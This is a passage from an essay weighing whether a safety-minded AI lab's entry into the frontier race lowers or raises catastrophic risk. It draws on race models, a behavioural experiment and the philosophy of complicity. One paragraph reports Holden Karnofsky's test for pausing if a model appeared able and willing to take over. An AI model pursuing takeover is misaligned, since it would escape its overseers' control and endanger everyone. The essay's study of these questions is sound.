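Moving the terms around gives (1 − *s*)*d* < *s*(*r* − *c*). The right-hand side is the gain from sometimes taking the place of a more dangerous developer. The left-hand side is the extra danger in all the cases where a rival builds the system anyway. Dividing by 1 − *s* gives the break-even condition:

*d* < *s*(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *s*).

Suppose the entrant has a 25% chance of building the decisive system and the rivals' risk is 20%. The careful lab's risk is 10% and the careless lab's is 18%. A more competitive race might make the entrant hurry too, in which case *d* also applies to its own system and the condition becomes *d* < *s*(*r* − *c*).

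| | Careful lab (*c* = 10%) | Careless lab (*c* = 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk if *d* is zero | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Largest *d* before entry stops helping, if only rivals become more dangerous | About 3.3 points | About 0.7 points |
| Largest *d* if the entrant becomes equally more dangerous | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |

If the careful lab's arrival raised its rivals' risk from 20% to 24%, the world would have been safer without it, even though its own system was half as dangerous as theirs would have been. The careless lab could do the same damage by raising its rivals' risk to 21%.

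The result depends heavily on the entrant's chance of building the decisive system. If the careful lab's chance were only 5%, entering would reduce the overall risk only if it raised its rivals' risk by less than about half a percentage point. A safety-minded lab therefore has a reason to race for the lead, but racing may make its rivals more dangerous.

With these numbers, it is a poor excuse for a careless lab to say that precautions would slow it down and let a worse developer win. Even if carelessness made the lab certain to win, the risk would be 18%, higher than the 17.5% from careful entry with a one-in-four chance of winning.

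*r* has to be the rivals' risk in the third world, where the lab's staff and money have moved elsewhere. If the rivals' risk is 20% with the lab in the field, but the staff would have lowered it to 17% by working elsewhere, then *r* is 17% and *d* is 3 points. Careful entry then does harm, because *d* exceeds the limit, which has fallen to about 2.3 points. Someone who used the rivals' present risk for *r* would miss this harm.

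If the lab's example or its research makes rivals safer, *d* is negative, and entry can help even if the lab never builds the decisive system. Whether *d* is positive or negative in practice is an empirical question.

The gain from replacing rivals also shrinks as they become more careful, and disappears once they are as careful as the entrant. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a good case for safety, it will match their safety measures, delaying its most capable models if necessary. If it keeps that promise, it should at least not become more dangerous than its careful competitors.

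### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the danger as a single event with no date. But developers release many models, each with its own risk, and a catastrophe in twenty years would be less bad for people alive today than one next year. An entrant that brought the risk forward without changing its total would still harm people alive today.

The formula also leaves out AI's potential benefits. If entry brought forward a cure for a common disease, some people might accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in return. Others would refuse any increase, and the formula can't settle who is right. It leaves out lesser harms too, such as fraud or lost jobs.

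The most serious problem is that nobody knows the four numbers. Carlsmith says that in AI it is often unclear whether an action helps or harms at all. The formula shows why, since the answer depends on the difference between two risks that people can only guess at.

The two guesses may also be wrong together. In the worst scenario Anthropic described in 2023, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so a careful developer's system would be about as dangerous as a careless one's. If there is a 50% chance that care makes no difference, the expected gap between the rivals' risk and the careful lab's falls from ten points to five, and the largest tolerable rise in the rivals' risk falls from about 3.3 points to 1.7. If the lab has overestimated its own care and its system is as risky as its rivals', any rise in their risk makes its entry harmful.

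## Whether one more developer makes the race more dangerous

The break-even formula gives how much an entrant can worsen its rivals' behaviour before its entry stops helping, but not how much it is likely to worsen it. Economists and philosophers have studied that question mostly with mathematical models of races. Some of their results compare a race with and without an extra developer, which is the comparison a lab needs when deciding whether to enter. Others concern only how a developer already in the race should behave. These don't settle whether a lab should enter, because a lab can do good by being careful in a race that it made more dangerous by joining.

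### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

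A team that trims its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. How far it goes depends on three things:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *µ* is the range of skill. If skill varies widely, cutting corners seldom changes who wins.
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

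Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Reducing precautions by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the team's precautions. It also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop reducing precautions when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which leaves precautions at the smaller of *µ*/(*en*) and 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

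Extra teams also raise the risk if all teams know each other's skill. If each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can lower the risk, because only teams with little skill cut corners, and one of them is less likely to win in a larger field. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a skill range of 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

In most versions of the model, another developer makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in the model all have the same motives, so the newcomer is as reckless as the rest. A lab that cares more about safety than its rivals would object that the model leaves out this difference.

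### Adding a careful team

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such a lab, but their model can be extended to include one by adding a third team to two that face a 50% risk.

| Third team | Its precautions | Its chance of winning | Precautions of the other two | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 | 50% |
| Has the same motives as the other two | 0.33 | 33% | 0.33 | 67% |
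| Takes every precaution | 1.00 | 4% | 0.48 | 49.9% |
| Cares only about preventing a disaster | 0.68 | 14% | 0.43 | 53.5% |

A team that takes every precaution rarely wins. The other two cut their own precautions slightly because they have one more rival, and this cancels nearly all the good the careful team does.

The team in the last row doesn't mind who wins, as long as there is no disaster. It could take every precaution, but it can prevent more disasters by beating its riskier rivals more often, so it lowers its precautions to 0.68, the best level given what the others have chosen. But the others also respond to the stronger competition, and the total risk rises. The world would have been safer without this team, even though its motives are excellent and its system is much safer than its rivals' (a 32% risk of disaster if it wins, against 57%).

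In this example, the third team lowers the total risk only if its precautions exceed the others' by more than half the scale. A developer can therefore be safer than its rivals without lowering the total risk. Different assumptions about skill and enmity would give different numbers, so we can't tell from the table whether any real lab does harm.

The table also shows that a lab can lower the risk by binding itself in advance. With three teams, the risk is 67% if the third behaves like the others and about 50% if it commits itself to every precaution. Such a commitment is valuable from a lab already in the race, though it barely justifies joining. Anthropic's early promise to pause was closer to a binding commitment than its present policy is.

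### The saviour premium

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar temptation among developers that are close to finishing. Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, but if the system turns out not to share human goals, both players suffer the catastrophe. Fear of a catastrophe therefore gives neither player a reason to let the other go first, because the harm to a player is the same whether it leads or follows.

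It no longer cancels if one player thinks its own system is safer. Going first then has an added benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

*D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

*D* is the cost of a catastrophe, and the two *π* terms are the chances that each player's system turns out safe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost ten times as much as building the system did, and a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. If it thought its rival equally safe, it would deploy once the system was worth about 1.1 times what it cost to build. Because it thinks its rival less safe, the premium would lead it to deploy even a system with no commercial value. Someone who counted both players' losses would want a system with a 90% chance of being safe deployed only if it were worth at least about 3.3 times what it cost to build.

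The developers who most fear a catastrophe and most distrust their rivals therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who reason this way.

The premium isn't a mistake if the developer is actually safer and its rival is about to deploy. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one is right. Hurrying may also erase a developer's safety advantage, since in the model a system's safety depends on how long its developer spends on safety research.

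Tan's most surprising result is that even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe deters neither player. This depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If the other would wait too, fear of catastrophe could hold both back. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins.

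The saviour premium applies directly only to labs already racing. It is also relevant to entry because the belief behind it can lead people to found a lab.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to hurry. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

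Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate, so each lab has to decide how much safety would make another month's delay worthwhile. Gan expresses the answer as a cut in cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. For a racing lab, the cut must be at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* measures how much a head start helps to win the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, the result is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and competition for the prize accounts for the other 7.5. A rule that set one pace for every lab would require a cut of only 0.25%, because one of the labs would win the prize whatever the pace.

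| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. The model adds a comparison with other arrangements, which depends on these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes three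 labs race at the assumed pace.

If every lab uses 25% of its computing power for safety, the risk from racing falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%, because the labs also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same share for safety lowers the risk to 4.1%.

Better safety methods also lead racing labs to speed up, which matters for a lab that hopes to justify its entry by the research it will share. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace, but only to 66% because they speed up.

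The rows for different numbers of labs suggest that another entrant makes the race more dangerous. Gan's main calculation assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's danger at a given pace. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one lab to five.

But this model also assumes that the newcomer is no different from the other labs. Gan also considers a case in which one of three labs spends almost nothing on capability research and the other two respond as they like. The risk is then 57%, no better than the 53% with only two labs, although the gap may come from how the model divides the danger between labs. A careful lab does so little good here because every lab goes through the takeoff period and adds its own danger. In the break-even formula, by contrast, a careful lab sometimes prevents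 a more dangerous one from building the decisive system. Anyone who expects several labs to reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time should therefore expect a careful entrant to do less good.

### When a careful entrant might help

Gan assumes that each new lab has its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, which fits a lab whose founders and investors would otherwise have gone to a rival. They find that adding firms leads them to shift resources from safety to speed. In their model, if there are enough firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

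But this model also gives some support to the argument for safety-minded labs. In the model, if one company convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors slow down too. Adding a government project that puts safety first can also make private firms more careful.

The result about commitment concerns a company already in the race. The government project does enter the race, but it doesn't need to satisfy investors or pay for its next model out of sales. A private lab would have to show that it can be equally cautious and still stay at the frontier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that cautious public entry can help in some circumstances.

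Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. A careful developer that goes first could then help the others by letting them learn from its experience. But the same model also produces a race to the bottom when going first brings a large advantage, and this race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

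### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. To test how people actually behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had participants race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one.

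The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players took about as many risks when the maximum danger was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

Later analyses suggested that players were reacting to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter.

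The second finding is weak. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Being ahead did not seem to make players who had just chosen Unsafe more careful. The evidence that people copy an opponent's risks is stronger, though both findings come from unplanned analyses.

Because every race had two players, the experiment can't show what a third would have changed. The setback also hit only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that a newcomer could do harm by quickly taking the lead, because the developers it overtakes may respond by taking more risks. Anthropic's commercial lead may have put this pressure on its rivals.

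### The self-fulfilling race

The developers' argument starts from the claim that others will build powerful AI anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that acting on such a belief can make it true. It is mainly about countries and begins with the payoffs that people who favour racing seem to assume. The table gives one side's payoffs, with the revised figures in brackets.

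| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 (revised to 3) | 2 (revised to 1) |

On the original figures, racing is better whatever the other side does, so both sides race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because a hurried race makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. Rivals could steal its models, for example, or sabotage its data centres.

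Even on the revised figures, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. So the table alone doesn't give anyone a reason to hold back. That reason has to come from the effect on the other side. A country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while a country that holds back can still use deterrence or negotiation. If racing makes the rival certain to race, the revised figures favour holding back as long as the rival would then race less than two-thirds of the time. (The authors warn against reading much into the exact numbers.)

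They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they don't think this is true of any real country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many people in the United States already talk as if the race had begun. If so, Amodei's warning that authoritarian states would carry on regardless is less certain than it sounds.

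The argument is harder to apply to companies. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could cite low government spending on frontier AI as evidence that countries were not racing. But the leading labs plainly do compete, so the better question for them is whether each new lab made the competition fiercer. If, as Häggström says, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind and Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI, then each attempt to make the race safer added a competitor that the next founders could distrust. That looks like a self-fulfilling race, though nobody can tell how fast the older labs would have moved without the newer ones.

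### If one lab left

Some critics think a leading lab could do more good by leaving the race than by staying in it. People often dismiss AI companies' warnings as advertising, but a warning would be hard to dismiss that way if the company gave up a profitable business over it. The public might also be receptive. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites a Pew survey from February in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Defenders of the labs answer that rivals would hire the departing lab's staff, take over its customers and carry on.

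Gan's figures support neither side completely, because in the model the rivals carry on when one lab holds back or leaves, but the risk still falls considerably. When one of three labs cuts its capability research to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. If the lab left, the risk would be 53%.

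In a companion model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone can stop for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If the leader pauses at the best moment and works on safety in the meantime, the risk of catastrophe is 29%, compared with 6.7% if both sides pause for two years.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether rivals would follow a lab that stopped for good. In its model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop permanently, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each firm continues whatever the other does while the risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, each would rather stop if the other does. At that point, if the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, one can stop and rely on the other to follow, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk.

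Two things can prevent this. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, each wants the other to stop first, and they may race until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop together.

By this reasoning, a lab that leaves early will probably not persuade its rivals to follow. But waiting is also dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down or pause while safety research catches up, and finds that two evenly matched firms may both pause when their technology is only slightly beyond what is safe, but race when it is far beyond. This model differs from the previous one partly because it lets firms start again after stopping.

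These results all concern labs already in the race, and the models behind them leave out voters and governments. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the political response matters most in unclear cases. Speaking for himself in an interview, he said that no particular level of capability would decide whether he paused. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. But if a company merely suspected that its model might be able and willing to take over, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might create the political will for serious regulation or lead other companies to stop, or people might laugh at the "safety doomers" and continue the race.

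This is a reasonable test, but it lets a company continue while its own danger signs are ambiguous, based on its own political forecast. Anthropic itself says the ambiguity could last until very powerful systems exist. The company making the forecast would also lose a great deal of money if it concluded that it should stop.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Carlsmith's reply

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would race even if it knew that all the others would hold back. The heads of two leading labs have suggested that they aren't in one. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both meant it, the labs' problem is mainly a lack of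 trust, which better ways of checking on one another could help to solve.

In November 2025, Carlsmith replied to the prisoner's-dilemma argument that some labs will race whatever the others do. That reply is weaker now because the four biggest labs have since endorsed a slower pace, although endorsing one is easy and none of them has promised to stop. Even if one rival would never stop, others might slow down. In Gan's model, most of the benefit of one lab's restraint comes from that lab's own slower pace, so restraint can help even if some rivals don't follow.

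Saying that rivals will never stop can also make them less likely to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that would gladly stop keeps racing if it is convinced that its rival won't. A lab that justifies its own work by saying its rivals won't stop is in effect telling them that it won't either, which gives them the same excuse.

The reply is also a defence of staying in a race already under way. People deciding whether to found a new lab have to ask how determined the existing developers would be without them, and whether a new competitor would make those developers more or less willing to stop.

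## Complicity in what others would do anyway

Suppose a lab's founders have checked, and their rivals really will build dangerous AI without them. The founders would still bear some responsibility for building it, just as a hired killer is responsible for a murder that the client would otherwise have hired someone else to commit. But the fact that someone else would do it often seems to matter morally, and philosophers have disagreed for half a century about how much.

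### George and the keener chemist

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's essay against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, a young chemist in poor health, can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research along faster. Alarm about this rival is one of his reasons for wanting George.

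In a second case, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one captive himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

Utilitarians judge acts by the total good and harm that result, so they conclude that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams objected to how easily they reach these answers. Their theory implies that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea he called negative responsibility. He thought each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. If Jim refuses, he fails to prevent the deaths, but he does not make Pedro shoot anyone.

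George's opposition to chemical weapons is also one of the commitments around which he has built his life, not just another preference to include when calculating the best outcome. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans change the result, his decisions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on a person's integrity.

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He did not conclude that people should always refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and he thought integrity alone doesn't settle such dilemmas. One difference he suggested between the cases was that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him, while the people George might protect are hypothetical, in the future or far away.

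A safety-minded lab resembles George in most respects. It takes up dangerous work partly to keep a more eager rival from doing it, and the people it hopes to protect are mostly far away and, unlike Jim's captives, haven't asked for its help. But the stakes are closer to Jim's, or much higher, which makes it harder to say that the founders' convictions should decide whether the lab does the work.

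Jim also knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a lab has to guess. Williams later accepted, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be. He also called it a cop-out to escape every such dilemma by doubting the prediction. But doubt is reasonable when the prediction is about how several companies will behave over many years.

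### Glover's scientist

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), considers a scientist who makes George's excuse. He notes that the same excuse would cover a chief torturer, since someone else is always willing to do the job. But he thinks we should judge acts by their results, so he can't call an act wrong if it makes no difference. He argues instead that our acts make a difference more often than people suppose.

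The scientist who takes the weapons job gives up whatever useful research he might have done, while the rival he displaces may have had no interest in doing anything useful. He also makes the work a little more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement. If he refuses on principle, he does something the other candidates would not have done, since they would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. He can then campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he plans to take the job and work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer every day, which may make him less honest in the rest of his life.

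Glover admits that these side effects may be tiny for an obscure scientist with a large family to feed, but they would have been large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. The founders of an AI company are closer to Russell. When well-known safety researchers start a frontier lab, other researchers may conclude that such work is acceptable. If such well-known researchers refuse to start one, people may ask why.

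"My part is too small to matter" is a different excuse, and Glover rejects it with a story about bandits. A hundred of them raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

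So an engineer can't excuse herself by saying that her work speeds up AI by only a few minutes. She can still say that the company would have hired somebody equally good, so AI would have advanced just as fast without her. The bean story doesn't rebut this second excuse, and according to Glover, neither does asking "What if everyone did it?" The fair version of that question is what would happen if every qualified person took the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change.

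Glover's view could also be disastrous if many people believed it. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains that people would use bad arguments of this kind to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover answers that a moral view can be correct even if its holders ought to keep quiet about it. A lab can't keep quiet, because it has to justify itself to staff, investors and governments, and a less careful company can then use the same justification.

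### Clean hands

Glover calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said there that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover suspects that people who live by this principle care too much about their own virtue, and that others suffer as a result. He compares them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks.

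In his later essay, Williams replied that the charge of self-indulgence concerns a person's motive. It applies to someone who refuses to shoot a captive because he is thinking about himself as a person who doesn't do such things, but not to someone who refuses because the act is detestable. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. A man who abandons someone who depends on him, for the sake of the general good, may care less about other people than about "himself caring about other people".

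A founder may enjoy being the responsible one in a reckless industry, and this could influence the decision to build AI as much as a wish for clean hands influences the decision to refuse. But an unattractive motive doesn't make a decision wrong. Glover warns against confusing judgements of people with judgements of what they do, and says we can admire Solzhenitsyn's character without adopting his principle.

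On the main question, Glover has the better case when extinction is at stake and the prediction is sound, because a founder who could greatly reduce that risk would need a very strong reason not to. Williams's case is stronger when the benefit is small or doubtful, because the founder would then be taking part in something dangerous for what may be little or no improvement.

### Taking part without making a difference

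George and Jim each act alone, but it takes hundreds of people to build a frontier model. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses such cases in *Complicity* (2000). Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong that others commit. His central example is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand bombers took part. If any one of them had stayed at its base, the city would have burned anyway. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would have been responsible for burning the city.

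Kutz concludes that people are accountable for a wrong a group commits if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. They need only intend to do their part, so an airman who joins in bombing a city is accountable for its burning even if he didn't want it to burn.

This removes the engineer's remaining excuse. She intends to do her part in building a model, so if building it is wrong, she shares in the wrong even if the company could have replaced her the next day. Investors who knowingly fund the model are in a similar position. Kutz also applies his theory to shareholders, whose legal liability is usually limited to the amount they invested.

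The theory fits rival labs less well. The bomber crews followed a common plan, whereas each lab is trying to beat the others. Kutz considers it a harder case when people without a common plan each contribute to a harm, as drivers do to air pollution. Belonging to the same industry therefore does not by itself make a lab complicit in its rivals' carelessness.

Kutz's principle is also about who shares in a wrong, not whether there is one. If careful entry is the lesser evil, the lab's engineers have joined in something justified. Some people inside an organisation are not doing their part at all. Schindler, for example, only appeared to take part in the war effort. Few safety researchers are like that, because most want the company's models to succeed and their tests help the company release them.

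### When complicity is the right choice

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, treats complicity as a matter of degree. Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a political theorist. For them, an accomplice is someone who contributes to someone else's wrong. How much blame the accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they contribute to it, what they knew or should have known, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

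Someone can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes the complicity worse. Regretting what one helps to bring about is therefore not a complete defence. The contribution also does not need to have made a difference, as long as it might have.

Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps across the border in Zaire. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps, took some of the aid and used the camps to regroup. Agencies that stayed were helping these men, but leaving meant abandoning sick people who had killed nobody. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed for a time. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those who stayed could have been complicit and still right to stay.

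Applied to frontier AI, their factors give roughly the following picture. The entries are inferences.

| | Contribution | Knowledge | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety-minded lab, to its rivals' careless building | Published methods, staff who leave for rivals, pressure to hurry | High | No, if it wants them to slow down |
| Investors, to their lab's building | Money for chips and staff | High for anyone who reads the company's own warnings | Usually profit, sometimes safety as well |
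| Engineers who make models more capable | Direct, though others could often do the work | High | Usually |
| Safety researchers | Indirect, when their work makes a release possible | High | In part |

The first row covers only the danger from other companies' models. A lab can't call itself a mere accomplice in the danger from its own models, because it builds and releases them. If doing so is wrong, the lab is the wrongdoer, and its investors and employees are the accomplices.

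An investor's contribution depends on whether the money reaches the company. Buying newly issued shares pays for more computing power, while buying existing shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly, although a high share price makes it easier to raise money later. Neither kind of investor can claim to be unaware of the risk if the company has told them in writing that its technology might wipe out humanity.

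Ending one's own complicity doesn't always help the victims. Around the turn of the century, the Canadian company Talisman was a partner in an oil venture whose revenues helped the Sudanese government fight a brutal civil war. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian oil company that was less open to such pressure. Talisman was no longer involved, but the government kept receiving oil money. A lab that stopped building frontier AI would not hand over its position so directly, since its rivals would have to hire its staff and win its customers. But the Talisman case shows why people who demand that a lab stop should say what they expect to happen next.

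### Profiting from a race one deplores

A company can take advantage of an injustice it did not cause. In *Taking Advantage of Injustice* (2013), Malmqvist asks what is wrong with doing so when the people affected gain and consent. The usual answer is that the company exploits them. Malmqvist thinks this answer is incomplete at best, and that the company also becomes complicit in keeping the injustice going. That complicity gives outsiders a stronger reason to interfere, because the deal then concerns more than the two parties to it.

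Exploitation can occur without complicity in injustice, and vice versa. A factory that pays fair wages but supports a government that jails union organisers is complicit in an injustice without exploiting its own workers. A trader who charges a lost hiker everything she owns for a bottle of water exploits her, but if she is lost only because she took a wrong turning, there is no injustice for the trader to be complicit in.

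Complicity often describes a lab's relation to the general public better than exploitation does. The race to build frontier AI is plausibly unjust, since it exposes people to a danger they never accepted, and a lab can help sustain that race without using anyone.

Making money from the race doesn't by itself show that a lab does this. A locksmith earns more when burglaries increase but isn't complicit in them. Unlike a locksmith's success, which doesn't encourage burglars, a frontier lab's success may well encourage its rivals. Investors see its profits and conclude that such companies are worth funding, and each new model gives competitors something to match. A lab that depends on its lead to pay its bills also has a financial interest in the race continuing, whatever its leaders think of it.

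A lab that deplores the AI race while profiting from it is probably complicit to some degree. It can reduce its complicity by working to end the conditions it profits from, for example by supporting binding limits that would cost it money. Amodei's calls for a slower pace and mandatory testing count in Anthropic's favour, but they would count for more if Anthropic gave up something substantial to help bring about either.

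It also matters whether the lab helped to start the race. Williams conceded that examples like his leave out how the person got into the situation. If Jim had sold the captain the rifles, it might still be best for him to shoot one captive to save the others, but he could hardly expect their gratitude. Zwolinski's defence of sweatshops likewise excludes companies that caused the hardship they profit from.

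Carlsmith says that Anthropic's researchers sped up AI with their earlier work on the GPT models. If so, they helped create part of the danger that Anthropic hopes to reduce. They could answer that somebody else would have built those models soon afterwards. That may be true, but on Kutz's view it would not remove their share of the responsibility.

Who started the race doesn't affect which option is safest now. But people who helped cause a danger have less of a right to avoid the burden of reducing it. A lab that helped start the race therefore has a weaker claim than a newcomer to keep profits that could have paid for more precautions.

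### Taking a job at a lab

An employee doesn't decide whether the lab exists. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he reasoned that, as a first approximation, a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If the institution does more harm than good, so will the typical recruit. But a particular job can do more good than harm even there, so he did not treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive. He knows people doing safety work he considers both good and right at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

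Carlsmith recognises that a job can do good and still be wrong to take. To judge whether it is wrong, he relies mainly on his intuition that some people he knows are right to work where they do. This is rather weak support, because most people tend to judge their friends' careers favourably.

Ben and Lawrence, in *Debate*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued over whether it is ethical to work at a company that makes AI more capable. They assigned the sides at random, so the arguments are not necessarily their own views. Ben, defending such jobs, began by granting that the companies risk human extinction, and offered four possible justifications:

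- You have a concrete account of how your work could prevent the catastrophe. Even a 10% chance of success might be enough.
- You can limit the damage from inside, and would resign publicly if something especially bad happened.
- You are senior enough to change how outsiders understand the danger.
- You would hold power that would otherwise go to someone who cares less about the danger.

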